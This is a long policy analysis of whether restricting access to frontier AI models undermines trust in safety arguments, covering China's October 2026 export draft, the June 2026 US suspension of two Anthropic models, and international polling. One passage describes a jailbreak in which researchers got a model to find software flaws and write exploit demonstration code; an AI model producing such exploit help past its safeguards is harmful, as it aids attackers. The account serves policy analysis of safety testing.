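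The 0.05 may also be too low. A self-interested company might withhold a model from everyone because it lacks the computing power to serve it, or because scarcity makes the product look impressive. If listeners put the probability of this at 0.2, withholding the model raises the neutral listener's belief only to 0.60 and the suspicious listener's only to 0.27. This matters for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from nearly all Americans too. That restriction is closer to withholding a model from everyone than any country list is, but the partners who got access were mostly large American companies, and a sceptic could reasonably see this as favouring Anthropic's own country.

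Self-interest and concern for safety can both motivate a restriction, and Anthropic's stated reasons for its 2025 ownership rule include both. Finding self-interest behind a restriction therefore doesn't show that the safety concern is false.

### What people in excluded countries have said

On 26 July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He complained about the supply of chips and limits on exchanges of skilled people, and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. He also said that AI's risks had drawn wide attention and that the world needed more agreement on how to balance development with security. Li therefore objected to a monopoly on AI but did not dispute its risks. This supports premise 2, or something close to it, but does not support premise 3.

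Six weeks later Anthropic announced its ownership rule. Chinese industry responded mostly with advertising. Zhipu, a Beijing developer now also known as Z.ai, offered Claude users free credit and a coding subscription at about a seventh of Claude's price. Chinese companies had courted OpenAI's customers similarly in mid-2024, when OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China. A company that makes such an offer may think its rival's safety rule is insincere, or may not care whether it is.

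Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who had worked at Anthropic for less than a year, left that September for Google DeepMind. He wrote on his blog that Anthropic's hostile statements about China made up about 40 per cent of his reason for leaving. Google doesn't offer Gemini in mainland China either, so exclusion alone can't explain why he preferred to work there. He objected to the reason Anthropic gave for its restriction. In his case, a vaguer explanation like Google's might have done less harm than Anthropic's frank one, so candour may not always build trust.

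Leaders elsewhere have complained more broadly about how AI is distributed. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that governance also means ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South. Two months later, President Paul Kagame of Rwanda said at a summit in Kigali that Africa must not be left behind again. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil told the BRICS summit in July 2025 that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for billionaires, which is itself a warning about a danger of AI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic serve all three countries. None of the three leaders accused American companies, in these remarks, of inventing a risk to keep the technology to themselves.

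Scholars come closer to making that accusation, though usually against Washington. An essay on the website of Fudan University in Shanghai describes a global licensing system in which a country's ability to train its own frontier models may depend on White House approval. It calls the Trump administration's measures more "aggressive and transactional" than the largely defensive framework they replaced. On this view, the United States trades access for political and economic alignment. Tuhu Nugraha's criticism of Project Glasswing was milder and mainly about early warning.

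### The companies' defence

Anthropic's best evidence of sincerity is the revenue it gave up. An executive told the Financial Times in September 2025 that the ownership rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic had put its annualised revenue at over $5 billion that August, so the loss was probably between 2 and 6 per cent of revenue. That is a substantial amount for a company that was already making large losses.

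It is less clear what the lost revenue shows about Anthropic's motives. A purely commercial company might also have cut off customers who could use Claude to train competing models. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, brought up the lost revenue again in February 2026, he was defending the company in a dispute with the Pentagon, and he presented it as proof that Anthropic had protected America's lead in AI at its own expense. An American official could reasonably find this persuasive, and so could a Chinese official, who would conclude that Anthropic is sincerely committed to keeping China behind. For both, the lost revenue is credible evidence that Anthropic is loyal to the United States, but not that it fears the technology.

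To show that it fears the technology, a company would have to make a sacrifice that someone who cared only about their country's lead in AI would refuse. For example, it could delay a release at home, or offer vetted Chinese safety researchers access that brings it neither revenue nor goodwill in Washington.

### Would governments have said this anyway?

All these statements come from people with something to gain by making them. China's foreign ministry had been accusing the United States of politicising and weaponising technology since at least the chip controls of October 2022. Beijing had already opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, nearly two years before Li's speech and Anthropic's rule. If a government is equally likely to make a complaint whether or not it believes it, the complaint is not evidence of what the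 government believes.

This means most official statements can't be used as evidence for premise 2. The premise may still be true, because a government can believe something it also says for tactical reasons. Routine complaints may also influence other listeners, such as a voter in Brazil who often hears the charge but never a reply.

Changes of position are better evidence, since a reflexive response should be the same before and after a restriction. The clearest support for the argument would be a government that backed limits on AI, lost access to a model, and then began to call the danger invented. None of the governments above fits that description, and China's recent conduct points the other way. Beijing had no access to Mythos and could easily have dismissed Anthropic's claims about the model's hacking ability as marketing. But according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on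 AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), models such as Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions. Beijing seems to have believed the warning and concluded that it needed the same capability, which is discouraging for anyone hoping for restraint but isn't a loss of credibility.

### China's October 2026 draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26. The ministries took comments until 15 November.

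The commerce ministry's stated reasons resemble those in American safety policy. In 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a question-and-answer statement, the ministry's spokesperson said that AI which writes and alters malicious code could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. The spokesperson warned that in the hands of non-state or malicious actors, it could endanger national security and "the common security of mankind" (in translation), and said that controls would guard against misuse and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) adds the ministry's assurance that the revision is routine and "does not target any specific country, region or entity".

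Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the draft's annex item by item, gives the thresholds. A large model would need an export licence if it meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

Licences would also apply to the design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and advanced AI agents, meaning those that can break a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once and use at least 200 tools. The bans include the malicious-code technology and models trained on what China classes as "core data". Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists agents that serve national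 defence, core government affairs and key information infrastructure.

The Biden administration used the same 10²⁶ training threshold in its now-abandoned export classification of model weights, which also exempted open-weight models.

### The exemptions

The ministry described what it would leave unrestricted in more detail than what it would control. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) summarizes how the draft treats different ways of accessing a Chinese model from abroad.

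| How a foreign user gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software service | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version running on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| From weights or papers that are already public | Outside the controls |
| From a new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| From a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Eligible for an automatic licence |
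| By installing a restricted model on local servers abroad | Licence needed |

A bank in Jakarta could therefore keep using DeepSeek's hosted service, but the Chinese developer of a top-ranked model would need a licence before the bank could install an unreleased version on its own servers. This is nearly the reverse of American geofencing. An Ethiopian developer, whom Anthropic turns away, could still send requests to a Chinese model.

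One part of the policy took effect immediately, on 16 October, and requires companies to register before they export any of the listed technologies. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered for open releases and overseas licensing. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this state approval, which is probably an overstatement because, as Token Runner points out, registration is not a licence. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models.

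### Testing the draft for self-interest

Outsiders' reasoning about Anthropic also applies to Beijing. Some of the draft is what a government worried about dangerous AI would write. The malicious-code ban and the licence requirement for AI that helps find software vulnerabilities cover roughly the abilities that led Anthropic to hold back Mythos. Treating hosted access more leniently than installation abroad also makes sense for safety, because a developer can monitor a hosted service and cut off abusers.

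Other parts fit a government guarding its lead. A model's rank has no direct bearing on how dangerous it is. The eleventh-best model may be nearly as good at writing malware as the tenth, and a model that drops out of the top ten because others have improved is as capable as before. The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That makes sense if the aim is to protect an advantage, but much less sense if it is to keep hazardous tools from criminals, who can do plenty of harm with older models.

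The draft containing the AI rules would also ban exports of production technology for perovskite solar modules, a newer and potentially more efficient kind in which Global Times says Chinese companies lead globally. The ministry cites the use of solar technology in space and defence. But Cui Fan, a trade professor whom the newspaper quotes in support of the draft, says that the catalogue protects the country's economic and technological interests and stops others from "cherry-picking" its best technologies. In China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), the chairman of a solar company welcomes a shift in competition "from price to quality and value". Nobody in either article seems to consider it awkward to combine security and commercial aims.

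The treatment of new open-source releases is the hardest part of the draft to reconcile with the safety rationale. The non-state actors the ministry says it fears could download these models too, so a policy designed mainly to prevent misuse would restrict these releases most. Instead, the draft offers an automatic licence, which the ministry says would let companies export almost as soon as they file. The most likely explanation is that Beijing wants to keep the users and goodwill that open models have won Chinese companies abroad.

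That also makes the draft weak evidence of what its drafters fear, since they would give up so little by adopting it. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that Yuyuan Tantian said AI companies could continue commercialising "as usual". Officials had apparently considered stricter versions. In July, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, people in the industry warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls.

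### Is safety a Western pretext?

Beijing can't easily sustain one version of this charge, that the danger is an American invention, when its own draft restricts exports because AI might escape human control. It had never quite made that claim. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the pairing of development and security in Chinese policy back to a 2014 declaration by President Xi Jinping. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for open source and sharing, but also for stronger risk awareness and for AI that stays secure and controllable. The October draft therefore continues a long-standing policy and is poor evidence that American exclusion changed anyone's mind in Beijing.

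A narrower charge remains, which is that Washington and its companies apply a real concern selectively, against China. Beijing can point out that its draft names no country, whereas Anthropic's announcement named China. But the draft applies only to exports, so it doesn't limit Chinese customers. The ministry also promised easier terms for technology that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li proposed in 2025, need for joint work. Favouring members ties access to political alignment, which the Fudan essay criticises the United States for doing, although membership is presumably easier to get than White House approval.

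Countries that lead in neither chips nor models could draw either of two conclusions from the draft. They could conclude that the danger must be real, since two rivals who agree on little else both warn of it. That agreement deserves some weight, but less than two fully independent warnings would, because part of Beijing's alarm came from Anthropic's own model. Or they could conclude that any country will talk about safety once it has something worth guarding.

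Early commentary from Singapore leaned towards the second. In July, before the draft appeared, Tan (2026) wrote in *China wants the world to use its AI* that China had spent four decades learning from the world and now had to decide how much to share. After it came out, The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) described anxiety among start-ups and research institutions that relied on Chinese models, and observed that Beijing "isn't shutting off the outflow now, but is making clear that it can". Two columns in one newspaper don't represent opinion across Asia, but they do show that people apply the self-interested reading to whoever holds the technology, Chinese or American.

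Chinese observers noticed the tension too. 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) relays Yuyuan Tantian's answer to people who asked why a country that preaches openness was suddenly restricting AI exports. The account said the purpose was to draw boundaries, not simply to restrict, and pointed out how much of the ministry's explanation dealt with what it would leave alone. That is a fair reply to a Chinese developer worried about losing foreign customers. A foreign government unsure whether Beijing is sincere about loss of control would learn more if the final catalogue refused an automatic licence to an open model with serious hacking ability, because Chinese companies would then have to give up something they value.

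## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and what other countries did next

China's October draft would leave foreigners free to use Chinese models over the internet. The United States did nearly the opposite on 12 June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals everywhere from Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans. The ban covered people in Britain, Canada and India, which all three American companies list as supported countries. If exclusion makes people doubt safety arguments, that doubt should have appeared in countries like these over the following months.

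### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the ban. Under the text, which is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government and AI developers deal with each new model in three steps:

- The director of the National Security Agency decides, through a classified testing process, whether the model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model".
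- The developer may volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The third step matters most abroad because it gives American officials a say in whether a bank in Frankfurt counts as trusted. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

A classified threshold fails Buchanan and Keohane's test of public reasons, for Americans and foreigners alike. But the order is open about its aims, promising a cybersecurity effort that "enhances both our national security and our global AI dominance", so a foreign official would hardly need to infer self-interest. Its safety argument is only about hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes an apparent shift away from the concerns of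 President Biden's rescinded 2023 order, such as aligning AI with human values, and towards protection against cyberattacks.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive work. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told reporters that the US government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

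Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordering it not to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere, without a licence. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg account in News Times.

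About 96 per cent of the world's people are not American. Anthropic's country list already left out 28 per cent of the world's population, so the directive took the models away from roughly another 68 per cent, including the citizens of every American ally.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that day. Its older models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak Anthropic had seen amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix the flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to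 recall a model, no company could release anything new.

Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models. It asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the suspension had not followed such a process.

### What the government was worried about

Researchers at Amazon, a customer and partner of Anthropic, found the jailbreak. In one case they also got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later reran the tests and found that every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it. The administration says Amazon raised the alarm and Anthropic failed to take it seriously, according to Axios'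 *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations mentions another explanation for the suspension, a claim that Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission. If that is right, the dispute was more about who controls access than about a jailbreak.

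The letter's legal grounds point to a third concern, that foreign military intelligence services might get hold of the models. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown finds several of these grounds new. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that power. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, such as China and Russia, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for applying it to all foreigners. The firm acknowledges that the models' reported hacking ability gave the government some factual basis for concern.

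The Commerce Department's available tool was export control, which applies to foreigners. The department may have chosen nationality as the dividing line because no statute let it take a model away from Americans. But a dangerous jailbreak is as dangerous in the United States as abroad, so a ban that applies only to foreigners looks like poor evidence of concern about the danger. People abroad have no good way to tell whether the department was limited by the law or simply favored Americans. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, didn't make it easier when he told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

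### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, and the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic, for Mythos 5 only. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. By the end of June, the two companies with the most restricted models had both let the US government influence who got them first. OpenAI got approval for an open launch in July.

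The Commerce Department lifted its export controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick, who based the decision on a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. Fortune (2026) reports that he also wrote about ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. In AI safety, alignment usually means getting a system to do what people intend. Lutnick's narrower use probably reassured few people outside the United States.

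| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public, where Anthropic offers Claude | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | General public, where Anthropic offers Claude | Approved US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists several changes and promises the company made. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It promised the US government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a shared industry standard and hoped the arrangement might become a template for global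 coordination, although it promised early access only to the US government.

Foreign Glasswing partners did not regain access to Mythos 5 when everyone else did. Although the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when to readmit them. Some foreign institutions had been seeking access since spring. European banks spent weeks in talks with Anthropic about using an earlier Mythos model to find weaknesses in their systems. In May, according to Payment Expert (2026), the US government intervened, partly because it was concerned that the model's abilities would spread too widely overseas.

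### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework that the executive order called for was ready in early August, but the White House kept it secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes its main contents, based on accounts from people who attended briefings. The framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. It was unclear whether a foreign government could ever be a trusted partner. Axios asked allies about this, but the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

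Later that month, CNBC reported that the government was now approving the partner lists for Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models, a decision the companies used to make themselves. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that the White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after June no developer could safely treat a government request as optional. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but OpenAI's conduct in June supports its argument.

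On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim as securing American systems before partners see the models. Asked why, an official replied, "Because they're American companies", and added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, whose director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second Anthropic model in a month that the institute had not received.

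The request lasted less than three weeks after it became public. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped it and that developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times carried the story in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026); neither the White House nor the companies had responded to it. Two days later, in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework bars sharing models with foreign governments. Whatever the framework's terms, American officials limited sharing with a close ally for at least part of September and October, then changed their minds.

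In the British case, exclusion damaged cooperation directly, rather than by first damaging trust, as premise 4 describes. The institute had tested Fable's safeguards in the spring and was willing to test the next models, but the American government prevented it.

### Three kinds of doubt

Foreign critics of the June ban could have doubted that the models were dangerous, that the decision was properly made, or that they could rely on American supply. Only the first doubt would do much damage to safety arguments, because the second is about the legitimacy of a decision and the third is about trust in a supplier.

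Few people expressed the first doubt outright. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, says that some people saw the original Mythos announcement as a publicity stunt. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), two academics at the University of Surrey, come closer to endorsing that view. They suggest that announcements about dangerous models may be part of a campaign of "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt" by companies that need enormous investment. But they don't conclude that the danger is invented, and most of their argument depends on it being real, since they want governments to treat access to frontier models as part of national cyber defence.

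The sceptics' best evidence came from Anthropic itself, which showed that much weaker models could reproduce the alarming result. This undermines the case for recalling Fable 5, but it is not evidence against Anthropic's separate claim that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

The second doubt was more common. RUSI asks who decides which users get which level of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse those who lose out have. It contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to a model, but under published legal powers. RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention but objects to the secrecy. Many of those who made similar complaints were American. Anthropic wanted a statutory process, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress wanted Congress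 to create one, and a legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

Foreign speakers mostly raise the third doubt. Woodward and Rogoyski write that a producing country can withdraw access in days, without notice and "without regard to alliances". RUSI warns that the United States can cut allies off from a model overnight. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, raised a similar concern in May, before the ban. He said that British banks still could not use Mythos to check their defences and that there seemed to be a political hold-up, although Anthropic was willing to share the model (Arizona Digital Free Press, *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*).

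Bailey's complaint only makes sense if he believed Anthropic's warning, since a central banker who thought Mythos was a sales trick would not much mind that his banks lacked it. Most others who complained about supply also treated the models as important enough to miss. Their complaints suggest that they wanted the tool because they took the hacking risk seriously, which counts against premise 3.

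The sample is small and heavily British, and academics and think tanks speak more freely than ministers, so it is a poor guide to what the Canadian or Indian government thinks. European leaders met Trump, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and other company heads at the Group of Seven summit in Evian, France, days after the ban, but RUSI says they did not discuss the directive. They may have been indifferent, or may have seen no point in arguing over a ban that might soon end. India's exposure to such a ban is clearer than its opinion of it. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, has agreed to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries, and another order like June's would take the newest models from most of them in an afternoon.

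Britain kept cooperating with the United States, and its conduct is better evidence than commentary. On 23 July, three weeks after Fable 5 returned, the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of a Chinese model's hacking ability. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that in October, as the White House gave way on testing, the British government was preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation. A government that had lost faith in the safety argument would not have pressed it then. But Britain may be the least likely country to break with Washington, so we can infer little from its conduct about how Brazil would behave.

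### Sovereign models, before and after June

A country that loses an AI supplier has good reason to look for another. RUSI expects the executive order and the June ban to encourage more "sovereign AI", which usually means AI that a country can build, or at least run, without a foreign government's permission. The evidence so far is hard to interpret because most of the programmes RUSI names are older than the ban.

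Several regional and national AI projects were under way before the June suspension, so they cannot be responses to it. President Gabriel Boric of Chile announced Latam-GPT, a language model for Latin America, in February 2026. SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, Sarvam in India, UlizaLlama in Africa and Falcon in the United Arab Emirates are all older. Their developers had their own reasons for building them, including American models' poor coverage of local languages. Singapore's national programme was already building on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

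Around the time of the ban, the European Commission put forward a technological sovereignty package that includes a Cloud and AI Development Act, intended to increase Europe's computing capacity. The Commission had promised the act in April 2025, so the ban can at most have helped the case for it. Around the same time, a British coalition including the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said it would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Companies of that size rarely form a coalition in a few days, so they were probably talking well before Lutnick wrote his letter.

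There is less to report on procurement. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy in June, so a public body worried about another suspension could demand a contract that compensates it for sudden loss of access. It could also require a supplier to keep a second model ready. Here too, the worry predates the ban. After Trump's tariffs of April 2025, Microsoft tried to reassure European customers by promising to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. The Commission was also working on a common cloud policy for public buyers in 2025. A purchasing rule that cited the Fable shutdown as its reason would be much stronger evidence that the shutdown affected procurement.

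The case for a move to Chinese models is similar. Qwen was already the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, by the time of RUSI's article. War on the Rocks, an American defence website, argues that each unpredictable pause in American access pushes developers and governments towards Chinese alternatives. That is plausible, but it is a prediction. Chinese models are also cheaper and have been improving quickly, so their share would probably have grown even without the suspension. The suspension seems to have strengthened the argument for existing plans, and perhaps brought them more money, without prompting many new ones.

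### How substitution could weaken an agreement

If the ban persuaded many governments to find other suppliers, it could make an international limit on AI harder to achieve for two reasons, even without changing anyone's beliefs about the risk.

First, more developers would have to agree. If a limit works only when every capable developer accepts it, and each independently accepts with a probability of 0.9, the chance that all accept is about 73 per cent with three developers and about 43 per cent with eight. The 0.9 is invented, and real developers' decisions would not be independent because they watch one another. Even so, each additional developer could hold out for better terms and would have its own data centres to inspect.

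The second is that threatening to withdraw access becomes less effective. Suppose a government values access to American frontier models at 100 and its best alternative at 40. Losing access would leave it 60 worse off, so it would accept inspections that leave it 30 worse off in order to keep access. If the alternative improves to 80, losing access would leave it only 20 worse off, and it would refuse the same inspections even though its view of the danger has not changed. The promise of access weakens by the same amount as the threat, so it becomes harder to trade assured access for safety commitments.

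Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, gives some idea of how good the alternatives are. The British and American institutes assessed this open-weight model together, and Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results. One test simulated a company network that takes 32 steps to break into and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the best closed models. In a separate test of 41 recent flaws in a browser component, it never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not see the full gap.

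A bank that wanted Mythos to find weaknesses in the bank's own systems would therefore give up a good deal by switching to Kimi K3, while someone who just wanted a coding assistant might give up very little. So American leverage is likely to last longest over users who need the most dangerous abilities.

Users who switch models also lose the safeguards that Washington had insisted on. Anthropic could fix the jailbreak for every Fable 5 user at once, but Moonshot can't do that for downloaded copies of Kimi K3, and the institutes found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The American framework doesn't apply to it either. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A policy that makes hosted American models less dependable but leaves open models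 alone could send cautious foreign customers to models that are harder to control.

### Why few countries can reach the frontier

A good reply to the first of these worries is that most countries can't afford to become frontier developers, however much they resent Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a leading model grows 2 to 3.5 times each year. At that rate, it would be about 8 to 43 times higher after three years. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. A British or Latin American model may serve its users well and still be far behind, in which case a treaty on the largest training runs can leave it out. On this view, the number of parties who must agree hardly changes, and the talk of sovereignty matters mainly for domestic politics.

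That holds for limits on who trains the largest models, but less well for limits on what models can do, because a country that cannot train Kimi K3 can still download, adapt and run it. Woodward and Rogoyski think smaller states can achieve this kind of sovereignty, meaning control over running a model and over the data it uses, but cannot keep pace with the leaders in training. They recommend open-weight models as a hedge, alongside shared regional projects and negotiated guarantees of access, but warn that this hedge is more exposed to politics than people assume. China's October draft, which came later, is a fair example of that exposure.

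Running a large model also takes chips, and the United States keeps much of its leverage there. A Malaysian company that switches from Claude to Kimi K3 no longer depends on Anthropic's account rules or on Lutnick's list, but November's chip rule still applies to any new data centre it builds to run the model.

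## What opinion surveys can and cannot show

Most of the foreign reaction to the June suspension came from officials, academics and think tanks. Pollsters have also asked the public about AI, in surveys totaling more than 120,000 interviews. These surveys give a good picture of whom people trust to regulate AI but are a poor guide to the effects of geofencing. The pollsters reached hardly anyone in the countries that American companies exclude, and they do not seem to have asked about access to models.

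### Whom the pollsters reached

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) has the best data on trust in foreign regulators, from surveys in 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covers the most countries. The polling company Ipsos runs an annual AI Monitor, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes the Monitor's 2025 results.

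Two academic surveys are more recent. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked people about military uses of AI.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Countries | Excluded countries among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
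| Melbourne and KPMG trust study | November 2024 to January 2025 | 48,340 | 47 | China |
| Pew Global Attitudes Survey | January to April 2025 | 28,333, plus a separate US sample | 25 | None |
| Ipsos AI Monitor | March to April 2025 | 23,216 | 30, with China supplied separately | China |
| Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment | December 2025 | 14,239 | 7 | China |
| Jungherr and colleagues' military AI survey | January 2026 | 9,000 | 9 | China |

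The main problem, shown in the last column, is that China is the only country in these surveys that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic exclude. Pew polled only countries that all three companies serve, and the other four surveys each include China. None covers Russia, Iran, Ethiopia or the Congo, so any comparison between served and unserved countries is a comparison between China and the other countries polled.

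All the fieldwork also predates June 2026, and three of the five surveys predate Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025. No cross-national poll since the suspension appears to have included a question about access.

### Trust in the United States as a regulator

Pew asked people how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". The results varied very widely between countries. In the median country, 55 per cent had at least some trust in their own country, 53 per cent in the EU, 37 per cent in the United States and 27 per cent in China.

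| Country | Trust the US | Trust China | Trust the EU | Have heard a lot about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79% | 79% | 72% | 17% |
| India | 64% | 27% | 44% | 14% |
| Kenya | 62% | 61% | 58% | 12% |
| Indonesia | 54% | 64% | 58% | 18% |
| United Kingdom | 37% | 24% | 56% | 41% |
| Brazil | 35% | 32% | 26% | 22% |
| Mexico | 24% | 38% | 35% | 19% |
| France | 21% | 17% | 47% | 52% |

People in all eight countries can open an account with any of the three American companies, yet trust in the United States varies by 58 points across the eight, so access doesn't guarantee trust. With a spread that wide, an excluded country could score almost anything between 20 and 80 per cent without looking unusual.

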